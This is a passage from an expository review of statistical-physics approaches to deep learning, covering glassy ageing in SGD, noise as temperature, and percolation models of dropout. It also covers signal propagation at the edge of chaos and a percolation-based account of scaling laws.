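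Hoffer and colleagues also discuss a simpler possible cause of the logarithm. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $e^{-w}$, which always decreases as the weight grows, so there are no barriers. The gradient shrinks along the way, so $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, and a weight that starts at zero reaches $w = \log(1+t)$. The weight is 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million, as in the barrier example. Soudry and colleagues proved that weights also grow logarithmically in logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes. Their theorem describes late training, after the classifier gets every example right, whereas Hoffer and colleagues measured an early phase, so it may not explain their curves. But it shows that a logarithmic curve alone is not evidence of barriers.

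### Ageing

Physicists use a sharper test than distance from the start. They cool a material suddenly, wait for a time $t_w$, and then measure how far it moves in a further time $t$. In a liquid at equilibrium, the result depends only on $t$. In a glass, it also depends on $t_w$, because a glass moves more slowly the longer it has sat, an effect called ageing. In the simplest case, the time a glass takes to rearrange noticeably is about as long as the time it has already waited, so a glass that has waited a day takes about another day.

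Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, applied the test to networks. For a network with $M$ weights, they measured the two-time displacement

$$\Delta(t_w, t_w+t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(w_i(t_w) - w_i(t_w+t)\bigr)^2$$

They compared the results with the spherical spin glass with three-spin interactions, the model behind the theory of Choromanska and colleagues. In that glass, the displacement curves for different waiting times coincide at first, then flatten into a plateau while the spins move around within one region. The curves eventually rise again, and this happens later for longer waiting times.

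After sudden cooling, a large spherical glass moves downhill past places with fewer and fewer downhill directions, so further descent takes longer and longer. This, rather than barriers, causes the slowing that simulations show even in this glass. The glass cannot cross barriers in any practical time, so its energy stalls near the threshold $-E_\infty$, as in Sellke's theorem. A network can therefore age like a glass without meeting a barrier.

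Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four networks, the smallest with about 60,000 weights and one of them an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million. They kept most of them training long after perfect accuracy on the training images. The loss hardly changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. During this fall the networks aged, meaning that their weights moved more slowly the longer they had trained. Ageing stopped once the loss came close to zero. The curves of mean squared displacement for different waiting times still differed in height, because the gradients of individual examples become more alike as the network fits them, which weakens the noise in SGD. When the researchers divided each curve by the noise at its starting time, the curves coincided and grew in proportion to $t$ at first, because the weights were diffusing along the bottom of the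 loss landscape.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that barriers cause the slowing. The networks reached the lowest possible loss, whereas a spin glass with as many spins would have stayed above its minimum for an exponentially long time. The displacement curves had no plateau. One of the four networks had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units and closely resembled a type for which a theorem rules out barriers when the layer is wide enough. It aged like the others. They attributed the slowing to a growing number of flat directions, along which the loss hardly changes.

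When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut that network's hidden layer to 10 units, so that it could no longer fit the data, the loss levelled off well above zero. The displacement curves coincided at short times and separated later, as in the spin glass. The researchers conjecture a phase transition between an easy regime for overparameterised networks and a glassy regime for networks with too few weights. The evidence for the glassy regime is thin, since they show only one such network. The evidence for diffusion at the bottom is also weaker for big networks. They did not train the 18-layer network long enough to show it clearly, and in still deeper networks the curves did not coincide as well.

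### SGD noise as temperature

Temperature sets the strength of random kicks in a physical system, and in SGD the batch size and step size do so. Let $V$ be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples reduces the variance to $V/B$, and multiplying by the step size $\eta$ gives each update a random displacement with variance $\eta^2 V/B$. If training time is the number of updates multiplied by $\eta$, one unit of time contains $1/\eta$ updates, and the noise adds a variance of $\eta V/B$. The ratio

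$$T = \frac{\eta}{B}$$

therefore acts as a temperature. Doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves it unchanged, a rule of thumb that engineers call linear scaling.

Hoffer and colleagues instead scaled the step size by the square root of the batch size, which keeps the noise per update constant. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 in this way lowered the temperature by a factor of 5.7 without reducing accuracy. Temperature alone therefore does not determine how well a network generalises, although the recipe also made training longer when measured in units of $\eta$. They report that linear scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10, but another group used it successfully on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

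Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, mapped how training depends on this temperature. They rewrote the squared error so that the outputs of the last hidden layer act as spins and products of the final weights act as couplings. They then trained a small tanh network to imitate a teacher network of the same shape. They trained only the middle layer, which had 32 × 16 weights, and copied the other layers from the teacher. For each combination of temperature and starting weight size, they used 100 different teachers and 100,000 updates.

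| Region | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, like a magnet | Low temperature, small starting weights | Loss as low as about $10^{-7}$ |
| Disordered, like a hot magnet | Temperature above about 1 | Fluctuations prevent learning |
| Jammed | Low temperature, large starting weights | Very slow movement, and the features at the end still resemble those at the start |

The jammed region is the one relevant to slow training. Park and colleagues compare it to a spin glass, but they attribute the slowness to tanh units flattening out at large weighted totals, not to barriers or conflicting couplings. The slope of tanh is 1 at a total of 0 and only about 0.0002 at a total of 5, so large starting weights make the gradients tiny even before the first update.

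The evidence for the diagram's temperature axis is weak, because all the runs used batches of 4. The experiment varied only the step size, so it did not test whether the ratio $\eta/B$ is what matters. At the upper boundary the step size is about 4, which is large enough that overshooting, rather than noise, could be stopping the network from learning.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, took the comparison with heat further. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output depend on the direction of the weights but not on their length $r$. The gradient is then at right angles to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem every noisy step lengthens it. Weight decay, a steady pull towards zero with strength $\lambda$, shortens it. Per update, noise adds about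 $\eta^2\sigma^2(M-1)/r^2$ to $r^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise in each direction, and weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda r^2$. These balance at

$$r = \left(\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2 (M-1)}{2\lambda}\right)^{1/4}$$

so a step size 16 times larger doubles the length. If $\lambda$ stands for pressure and $r^2/2$ for volume, and the temperature is suitably defined, this formula becomes the ideal gas law, $pV = RT$.

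The group trained a thin residual network with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million updates at each setting. The lengths followed the formula except when both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ were large. The balance of noise and weight decay gives the formula without any thermodynamics, so the group also tested the Maxwell relations, which connect the entropy of a gas with its pressure, volume and temperature. In a network, entropy measures how widely the weights spread in the long run. The theory predicts that the entropy's sensitivity to $\log\eta$ exceeds its sensitivity to $\log\lambda$ by exactly $(M-1)/2$, and the measured difference agreed to within about 3 per cent.

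This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the entropy is the sum of $(M-1)\log r$ and a term for the spread of directions, and by the formula for $r$ the first term alone gives the whole difference of $(M-1)/2$. The agreement also shows that the directions depend on $\eta$ and $\lambda$ almost entirely through their product. Two other planned tests could not be run on real networks because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which makes the quantity that acts as energy an unknown function instead of the loss. The noise strength also varied with the settings, although the theory treats it as constant.

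A system in a stationary state does not age, because its statistics no longer change. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose a thin network partly because an overparameterised one can fit all the data, after which the SGD noise fades and the network may settle at a minimum. They showed that a network with few weights need not age if SGD is noisy enough.

### Separating the possible causes

Changing the temperature can also reveal barriers, because the time to cross a barrier of height $E$ grows as $e^{E/T}$. If the crossing takes about 22,000 steps at one temperature ($E/T = 10$), it takes about 485 million at half that temperature. Halving the temperature only doubles the time a particle takes to diffuse across level ground, and it does not change the time a particle takes to slide downhill.

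In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) ran this test on about 10,000 networks, each with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The networks sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. After an initial period of SGD, they switched to full gradients plus artificial noise of a fixed strength, because SGD's own noise changes during training and differs from thermal noise. They then measured how long 10 per cent of the weights took to move by more than a small threshold.

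At high temperature, the movement time was proportional to $1/T$, as for free diffusion. In networks with too few weights and in networks with a penalty on large weights, it stopped changing below a certain temperature, because the slope of the landscape then moved the weights more than the noise did. These two kinds of network aged at low temperature. The overparameterised networks followed $1/T$ at every temperature tested and did not age. The movement time did not rise exponentially as the temperature fell in any of the networks. Movement times measured on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

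They also looked for caging, the plateau in the displacement that appears when particles in a glass are trapped by their neighbours and then escape. They saw a small plateau in some networks, but it remained when they turned the noise off, so escape over a barrier cannot explain it. The share of weights that had stayed within the threshold fell roughly as $t^{-0.48}$. This is close to the exponent of $-0.5$ in a simplified theory of glasses, but the formula for free diffusion, which they use for the same share, also falls as $t^{-0.5}$ at long times, so the exponent does not distinguish a glass from free diffusion.

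| Possible cause | Expected sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Time to move rises exponentially as noise weakens | Absent in the networks of Kerr Winter and Janssen |
| Flat directions | Ageing even in networks without barriers | The wide one-layer network of Baity-Jesi and colleagues |
| Shrinking gradients | Slow movement from the start, with high loss and tiny gradients | The jammed networks of Park and colleagues |
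| Shrinking noise | Displacement curves coincide after division by the noise | Networks of Baity-Jesi and colleagues once the loss was near zero |

Slow movement can have different causes at different stages of one training run. The case against barriers is strongest for overparameterised networks, the kind engineers usually train, but Kerr Winter and Janssen caution that the networks they studied differ greatly in size and design from modern language models. They also did not vary network size at a fixed ratio of weights to examples, so they could not check how the results change with scale.

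The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the landscape as connected wide valleys, because researchers have found paths of nearly zero loss between separately trained networks. Movement can be slow even along these flat valleys if they contain narrow passages and dead ends. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late SGD as diffusion through a porous material, like the stone used to introduce percolation. In this model, the shape of the regions of equal loss limits the speed, even though the weights have no hills to climb.

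### Landscapes that are rough at many scales

Physicists classify diffusion by how the squared displacement grows with time. Growth as $t^{\gamma}$ is ordinary diffusion when $\gamma = 1$ and anomalous otherwise. Logarithmic growth is slower than any positive power of $t$. Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, found that weights spread faster than in ordinary diffusion early in training. This is consistent with the logarithmic law of Hoffer and colleagues only if the two groups observed different periods of training.

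Chen, Qu and Gong attribute the fast movement to a landscape that is fractal, meaning that it looks rough at every magnification. They measured how the squared difference in loss between pairs of points along the path of SGD depends on the distance between them. The landscape appeared fractal at the start, and SGD then moved into flatter regions. Because the method uses only points that SGD visits, it cannot separate the shape of the landscape from the effect of the optimiser. Fast spreading could also have a simpler cause, since weights that move steadily in one direction have a displacement proportional to $t$, and so $\gamma = 2$, even if the landscape is not fractal.

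In *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, Ly and Gong (2025) model the loss landscape as multifractal, meaning that its roughness varies from place to place. The diffusion exponent in their model changes during training, which could account for both fast and slow periods of movement. The model also produces clusters of equally good minima and the edge of stability, where the curvature of the landscape stays near the largest value at which training is stable for a given step size. On a bowl with curvature $h$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta h$, so the weights diverge once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, or 20 for a step size of 0.1. According to Ly and Gong, multifractal structure and anomalous diffusion together lead optimisers to flatter regions, and these effects arise without fine-tuning of parameters.

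Accounting for so many features with one model is an achievement, but those features were already known. Predicting something unmeasured, such as how the diffusion exponent changes with the network's width, would be a stronger test.

### Learning first, overfitting later

Spin-glass theory also offers equations of motion. Dynamical mean-field theory does not track individual weights. It follows a few averages, such as the correlation between a unit's weights at two different times, and in a very large system these averages obey equations of their own. The displacement curves of the spherical glass come from equations of this type. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, applied the method to a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

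$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The inputs are random. Each label depends on a single hidden direction in the input space, plus noise, so a good network must find the direction and ignore the noise. To keep the equations manageable, Montanari and Urbani replace the error on each example with a normally distributed random function that has the same average and the same correlations. They follow smooth downhill movement without SGD noise.

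If the output weights $a_i$ start small, training has three stages. First, the network finds the hidden direction in a time that does not depend on the width, and its training and test errors fall together. The training error then falls slowly for a long period while the test error barely changes. At times of order $m$, the network starts to memorise the noise. The training error goes to zero, but the test error rises because the network loses the hidden direction. In the end it predicts no better than a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

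A bound on the network's complexity explains the delay. Fitting noise with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions requires output weights with an average size of at least a constant times $\sqrt{n/d}$. Montanari and Urbani fix the ratio $n/(md)$, so this minimum is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. In the theory for pure noise, the output weights grow roughly as $t/\sqrt{m}$ after an initial period, so they reach $\sqrt{m}$ only when $t$ is about $m$. A network 100 times wider therefore takes about 100 times longer to overfit. Because the ratio is fixed, the wider network is also trained on 100 times more data, so the result does not cover enlarging a network while keeping the same dataset.

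Training is slow here because the size of the output weights changes slowly. Everything else adjusts quickly, so the training error at any moment is close to the value it would reach if the output weights stayed at their current size. In an intermediate stage of the pure-noise case, at times of order $\sqrt{m}$, each hidden unit moves like a mixed spherical spin glass, and the units influence one another only through the output weights. But the training error barely changes during this stage.

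The starting weights determine whether the separation occurs. If the output weights begin at a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{m}$, the network can already fit the noise, and it does so in a time that does not grow with width. By then it has learned only the best linear approximation to the rule. This is a reason to start with small output weights and to stop training early. The safe period for stopping should lengthen with width when the data grow in proportion. When the separation occurs, generalisation comes before memorisation, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

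Montanari and Urbani compared the equations with SGD on two-layer networks with 200 input dimensions. The predicted errors and output weights matched the experiments well, even though the theory leaves out SGD noise and simplifies the error. When they divided time by $m$ and the output weights by $\sqrt{m}$, the pure-noise curves for different widths nearly coincided. They also proved a lower bound on the time to overfitting without relying on the mean-field equations. The theory covers random inputs, one hidden layer and, in its complete form, a single hidden direction.

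## Percolation through a network's layers

Training can also fail because information about the input never reaches the output, a simpler reason than a glassy landscape. Percolation suits this problem because a network's units and weights form a graph that signals must cross. Sometimes connections are missing, as in dropout, a common training technique. In other cases every connection is present, but the differences between inputs fade on the way to the output.

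### Dropout as site percolation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting. Each training step switches off a random selection of hidden units, computes the gradient for the remaining network, and updates only the remaining weights. Since any unit may be missing at the next step, the network cannot depend on a few of them. DropConnect, a later variant, removes individual weights instead of whole units.

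*Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (Devlin and Sanders, 2025) treats each training step as a percolation experiment. The graph has an input layer, $L$ hidden layers and an output layer, each with $W$ units, and every unit links forward to every unit in the next layer. Dropout is site percolation on this graph, and dropconnect is bond percolation. Here $p$ is the probability of removal, so a higher $p$ means fewer connections, the reverse of the convention for the porous stone.

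If no path survives from input to output, the network gives the same output for an image of a 3 as for an image of a 7, so the gradient from that training step contains no information about how images relate to labels.

With dropout, a path survives exactly when every hidden layer keeps at least one unit, because any surviving unit links to all the survivors in the next layer. A layer loses all its units with probability $p^W$. The layers are independent, so the crossing probability is

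$$\theta = (1-p^W)^L$$

For 100 hidden layers and a drop rate of one half, $\theta$ is about 0.04 with 5 units per layer and 0.91 with 10. With 1,000 units per layer, the chance that at least one layer is empty is about $10^{-299}$.

### Why width must grow like the logarithm of depth

The average number of empty layers is $Lp^W$, and when $p^W$ is small, $\theta$ is close to $e^{-Lp^W}$. If the width stays fixed while the depth grows, this average grows without limit, and almost every step finds the network cut. If the width grows in proportion to the depth, $p^W$ shrinks exponentially, and a path almost always survives, whatever the drop rate. A threshold strictly between 0 and 1 needs a width in between. Setting $W = c\ln L$ gives

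$$Lp^W = L^{\,1 + c\ln p}$$

The exponent is negative when $p$ is below $e^{-1/c}$ and positive above it, so the percolation threshold is $p_c = e^{-1/c}$. At the threshold the average number of empty layers is one, and $\theta$ tends to $1/e$, or about 0.37.

For a threshold of one half, the width must be the base-2 logarithm of the depth. That is about 7 units for 100 layers and 20 for a million. The change from crossing to not crossing becomes sharper as the network grows:

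| Drop rate | 100 layers of 7 units | 1,000,000 layers of 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | about $10^{-16}$ |

The formula is the same as for a chain of $L$ links, each of which breaks with probability $p^W$. If that probability is fixed, a long enough chain almost certainly has a break somewhere, but a width that grows logarithmically with depth lowers the probability just enough to compensate. Because a single empty layer is what disconnects the network, the network at its threshold lacks the large clusters full of holes that a grid has at its own.

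Dropconnect is harder to analyse because a cut can build up over several layers. If the input reaches $n$ units in one layer, it misses a given unit in the next with probability $p^n$, since all $n$ weights between them must be dropped. With 100 hidden layers and a drop rate of one half, the crossing probability is about 0.12 for 3 units per layer and above 0.999 for 5. Dropconnect needs less width than dropout because there are $W^2$ weights between two layers but only $W$ units in each, so the critical width grows as the square root of the logarithm of the depth. Devlin and Sanders prove that when $W = \sqrt{c\ln L}$, the threshold drop rate lies between $e^{-4/c}$ and $e^{-1/c}$, but its exact value is unknown.

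### How far the weights can move

Devlin and Sanders connect the crossing probability to training with a theorem. If $w_0$ is the starting weight setting, $w_T$ the setting after $T$ steps, and $\alpha_t$ the step size at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_T - w_0\rVert \le M\,\theta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_t$$

where $M$ is a constant. The weights move only at steps where a path survives, which is a share $\theta$ of them, and the average movement at such a step is at most the step size times $M$.

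The theorem has two conditions. First, the average size of the gradient must stay below the same $M$ however large the network becomes. This is a substantial requirement because gradients can grow exponentially with depth. Second, the gradient must be zero whenever no path survives. Networks without biases (constants that units add to their weighted totals) meet this condition if their activation functions give zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh do. When no path survives in such a network, its output is zero whatever the weights are, so small changes to the weights don't affect the loss.

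With 100 hidden layers, 5 units per layer and a drop rate of one half, about one step in 24 has a path, and longer training can make up for the lost steps. With 2 units per layer, the share falls to about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, and at a constant step size the weights would need trillions of steps to move appreciably. Engineers often shrink the step size during training, which increases the number of steps needed. If $\alpha_t$ falls as $1/(t+1)$, the sum of the step sizes grows only as the logarithm of $T$, so at a fixed width the number of steps must grow doubly exponentially with depth. These are minimum training times, and the theorem does not guarantee that training succeeds after them.

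Earlier work had proved that dropout converges under suitable conditions if the network stays fixed and training goes on indefinitely. The two results are compatible, because a fixed network eventually gets enough steps with a path. Deepening the network while keeping the training time fixed eventually leaves too few of these steps.

A network with biases still produces an output after a cut, so its weights and biases can keep changing. For this case Devlin and Sanders offer a heuristic argument. They split the loss that dropout minimises into two parts:

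$$D(w) = \theta\, D_{\text{path}}(w) + (1-\theta)\, D_{\text{no path}}(w)$$

$D_{\text{no path}}$ does not depend on the inputs, and it dominates the loss when $\theta$ is small, so training mostly adjusts an answer that is the same for every example. They also consider a modified dropout that skips every training step without a path. The theorem applies to this version even with biases, although its loss, $\theta D_{\text{path}}$ plus a constant, looks like a better target. They argue that if the modified version stalls, ordinary dropout probably has trouble too, though its weights may keep changing without the network learning anything useful.

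Devlin and Sanders say they have not shown that practical architectures enter this regime, and they leave open whether the effect measurably slows training. The formula implies that ordinary fully connected networks are unlikely to enter it, because their layers have hundreds or thousands of units. The shortcuts in residual networks would also preserve a path past an empty layer, provided dropout is not applied to the shortcuts.

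### When differences between inputs die out

Dropout does limit trainable depth in practice. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers and found that a drop rate of only 1 per cent limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. A loss of all paths through the network cannot explain this limit, because even with 10 units per layer, the chance of dropping every unit in a given layer would be $10^{-20}$.

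Their explanation starts from untrained networks. The starting weights are random with variance $\sigma_w^2/W$, and the biases are random with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Two different inputs go through the same network, and $c$ is the correlation between their signals at some layer, so $\rho = 1 - c$ measures how much they still differ. In a very wide network, each layer multiplies a small difference by

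$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \,\langle \phi'(z)^2\rangle$$

where $\langle \phi'(z)^2\rangle$ is the average squared slope of the activation function $\phi$. If $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs end up looking alike. If $\chi$ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where even tiny differences grow until similar inputs look unrelated. The boundary, $\chi = 1$, is called the edge of chaos.

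In the ordered phase, differences fade over a depth scale of $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$ layers, which is about 9.5 for $\chi = 0.9$ and 99.5 for $\chi = 0.99$. The squared size of the gradient is also multiplied by $\chi$ at each layer as it travels backwards. Over 100 layers, this multiplies it by about 0.00003 for $\chi = 0.9$ and about 14,000 for $\chi = 1.1$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network can learn only if its depth is not much greater than $\xi$. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks learned up to a depth of about $6\xi$, with no obvious dependence on the dataset or the optimiser. They had no explanation for the factor of 6.

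### The absorbing state

Physicists similarly use directed percolation, in which links lead only forwards in time, to model whether activity dies out or spreads. *p-Adic statistical field theory of fluctuation effects in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) applies it to a deep network with random links, in which a unit switches on if at least one linked unit in the layer before is on. Once a layer has no active units, all later layers are inactive too. Physicists call this an absorbing state because the system can enter it but never leave. The University of Tokyo's *Common feature between forest fires and neural networks reveals the universal framework* (2025) gives the example of a fire that has burned out.

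When the sites form a line and each one can pass activity to two sites at the next time step, activity can survive only if each link is open with probability above about 0.645. This is higher than the square grid's ordinary bond threshold of 0.5 because a directed path cannot turn back to get around a gap.

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, observed that a pair of signals in a deep network also has an absorbing state. If the two signals become identical at one layer, they stay identical, because every later layer computes the same thing for both.

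| Directed percolation | Deep random network |
|---|---|
| Time | Depth |
| Share of active sites | Difference $\rho$ between two signals |
| No active sites | Two identical signals |
| Probability that a link is open | Size of the random weights |

For very wide, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, Tamai and colleagues derived an equation for how the difference changes with depth $l$ near the critical weight size $\sigma_c$:

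$$\frac{d\rho}{dl} = \gamma(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)\,\rho - \kappa\rho^2$$

where $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ depend on the activation function and the bias size. Below $\sigma_c$, the difference dies out exponentially. Above it, the difference settles at $\gamma(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)/\kappa$, which grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so the critical exponent $\beta$ is 1. The depth scale near the threshold is proportional to $1/|\sigma_w - \sigma_c|$, so its exponent, $\nu$, is also 1. These are the exponents of absorbing transitions in mean-field theory, where every site affects every other.

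In a network initialized exactly at the threshold, the edge of chaos, the difference falls as $1/(\kappa l)$ for smooth activations such as tanh. For tanh with $\sigma_b = 0.3$, $\kappa$ is about 0.233, and a difference of about 0.043 remains after 100 layers. With ReLU, the difference falls faster, as $1/(\kappa l)^2$ with $\kappa \approx 0.150$, because two nearly equal signals can fall on opposite sides of the kink at zero, so that one passes and the other does not. After 100 layers, only about 0.0044 remains, about a tenth of the difference that remains with tanh.

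In convolutional networks, each unit receives signals only from nearby units, so a difference spreads from place to place like a fire. With infinitely many channels (parallel sets of filters), mean-field theory still applies. With few channels, random fluctuations matter, and Tamai and colleagues argue that the exponents should change to those of directed percolation. Physicists know these values from studies of other systems. They depend on the number of spatial dimensions:

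| Network | $\beta$ | $\nu$ | Fading at the threshold | Origin of the exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, smooth activation | 1 | 1 | $l^{-1}$ | Derived from the network equations |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional, 10 channels | 0.276 | 1.734 | $l^{-0.16}$ | Taken from directed percolation |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional, 5 channels | 0.58 | 1.29 | $l^{-0.45}$ | Taken from directed percolation |

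At the threshold, a 100-fold increase in depth would shrink the difference by a factor of 100 in the fully connected network but only by a factor of about 2 in the one-dimensional convolutional network.

Tamai and colleagues tested the exponents by rescaling curves of $\rho$ against depth for different weight sizes, which should all fall on one curve if the exponents are right. For fully connected networks, curves from the infinite-width equations did so with several activation functions. For convolutional networks, they simulated up to a million random networks, and the curves coincided reasonably well. In one dimension, the curves tilted apart near the threshold, which Tamai and colleagues attribute to two signals almost never becoming exactly identical. They also chose the threshold weight size that made the curves coincide. The agreement supports directed percolation, but it is weaker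 evidence than an independent measurement of the exponents would be, since slightly different values might have fitted almost as well.

### Dropout as a source of differences

Dropout removes the absorbing state. When two copies of the same image go through the network with different random units switched off, every layer adds a new difference between their signals. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that this keeps the depth scale finite even at the edge of chaos. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, found that when the drop rate $p$ is small, the depth scale at the edge of chaos is proportional to $p^{-1/2}$ for smooth activation functions and $p^{-1/3}$ for ReLU. Dividing the drop rate by eight therefore multiplies the depth scale by about 2.8 with tanh but only 2 with ReLU.

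These fractional powers imply that spreading a fixed amount of dropout evenly across layers is the worst choice for carrying signals. With a smooth activation, two layers with a drop rate of 0.1 each shorten the depth scale in proportion to $\sqrt{0.1}+\sqrt{0.1} = 0.63$, whereas one layer with a rate of 0.2 shortens it in proportion to only $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$. A separate argument for placing the dropout near the input is that noise added early reaches more of the later layers.

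Fernandez Sarmiento tested the placement of dropout by moving a block of three layers with a drop rate of 0.2 through a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The final test loss was 1.82 with the block next to the input and 3.62 with it next to the output, while accuracy fell from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. The result supports early placement but does not test the exponents, because every run concentrated dropout by the same amount. Compared with even spreading at the same average rate, concentrating dropout early reduced the lowest test loss during training by only 1.4 to 2.5 per cent. Most of the benefit came after that lowest point, when the evenly spread networks overfitted.

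### What follows for initialisation

In theory, very deep networks should start near the edge of chaos, but Tamai and colleagues find that they must also be wide enough. In a network of width $W$, fluctuations add a term $-\mu\rho/W$ to the equation for $\rho$, so differences eventually die out exponentially even at the threshold. They fitted $\mu \approx 0.66$ for tanh with $\sigma_b = 0.3$ and concluded that $W$ should be at least $\mu L$, or 66 units for 100 layers. By comparison, dropout at a rate of one half needs only about 7 units per layer to have a fair chance of leaving a path. The width needed to preserve the signal grows in proportion to depth, whereas the width needed to keep a path open grows only as the logarithm of depth.

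Depth must also suit $\kappa$. Tamai and colleagues study the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. In very wide networks trained with squared error and small steps, this kernel stays constant and determines the whole course of training. If $\kappa L$ is too small, a step on one input changes the output for every other input almost equally, so the network learns slowly to tell them apart. If $\kappa L$ is very large, a step on one input changes the output for every other input by a third as much as it changes its own, however similar the inputs are, so the trained network's output for a new input hardly depends on that input. The acceptable range of $\kappa L$ spans at least a factor of 100, so it is a loose guide.

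The same analysis applies to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small slope. A slope of 0.01 reduces $\kappa$ by only 2 per cent, consistent with reports that it makes little difference to performance. A slope of 0.27 halves $\kappa$ and so should double the best depth, but Tamai and colleagues did not test this prediction directly.

Experiments show that the exact initial weight scale matters less in shallower networks. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) compared ReLU networks initialised at the critical scale with others initialised across a wide range around it. In networks with fewer than about 20 layers, it found no statistically significant difference in training speed or generalisation, with or without dropout. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts training difficulties only when the depth exceeds several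 times $\xi$.

A more serious challenge is that the edge of chaos may be the wrong threshold for predicting whether a network can learn. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks train poorly along most of the edge of chaos unless their biases are very small. Even where differences between inputs survive, the strength of each signal can quickly settle to a fixed value, which erases other information. In tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 units, trained on MNIST, learning began near the weight size where signal strength responds most sharply to a change in the weights. That weight size coincides with the edge of chaos only when the biases are zero.

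They also measured avalanches, the stretches of depth over which a signal stays stronger than it was at the input. In a plain tanh network, the number of avalanches lasting $D$ layers fell roughly as $D^{-1.53}$. Mean-field directed percolation would give $D^{-2}$, and Ghavasieh and colleagues instead place these networks in the class of Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its regions flip. *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains how both exponents can occur. It models signal strength as a randomly moving particle, which moves freely or in a trap depending on the activation function. Free movement gives an exponent of 3/2, the same as for the time a simple random walk takes to return to its start, and the trap gives 2.

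Whether a deep network behaves like directed percolation, and with which exponents, therefore depends on its architecture, its activation function and whether one measures a single signal or the difference between two. Ghavasieh and colleagues found that three residual networks had avalanche exponents consistent with mean-field directed percolation. Tamai and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may let signals escape the absorbing state, because a shortcut carries an earlier difference past a block in which that difference dies out.

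All these results describe networks before training, and training changes them. Fernandez Sarmiento measured the correlation between signals from different CIFAR-10 images in a 12-layer ReLU network with a drop rate of 0.1 per cent. At the last layer, the correlation was 0.90 before training and 0.76 after 35 passes through the data, so the trained network kept the images further apart than the random one.

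## Clustered data as an explanation of scaling laws

Percolation can describe the data a network learns from as well as the network itself, and Brill used it to describe the data in order to explain scaling laws. Many explanations of these laws assume a power law in the data, whereas Brill tried to derive it from the power-law cluster sizes at the percolation threshold. The model combines two earlier theories, one in which larger networks learn more separate skills and one in which they approximate a single function more finely.

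### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantisation model in 2023. It treats a large prediction problem, such as guessing the next word of any text, as a collection of separate subtasks called quanta. Learning the $k$-th most useful quantum lowers the loss in proportion to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and networks learn the quanta in order of usefulness. After a network has learned $n$ of them, the remaining loss is proportional to

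$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha = 1$, learning the ten most useful quanta leaves about 6 per cent of the loss, and learning the 100 most useful leaves about 0.6 per cent. If the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its size, the loss falls as a power law in model size, with exponent $\alpha$.

The loss falls more slowly with data than with network size. A dataset of $D$ examples contains the $k$-th quantum about $D\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ times, and a network can learn only the quanta that appear at least about once. The number of quanta learned is therefore $n \sim D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, making the network 100 times larger reduces the loss to a hundredth, but using 100 times more data reduces it only to a tenth.

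*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this argument to training that repeats the same text many times. Repetition cannot teach rare skills that the text does not contain. In its version, the model's size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of learned quanta, and the loss depends only on that number. The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on how much unique text there is. The usual formula for language models lacks this dependence because it adds separate terms for size and data.

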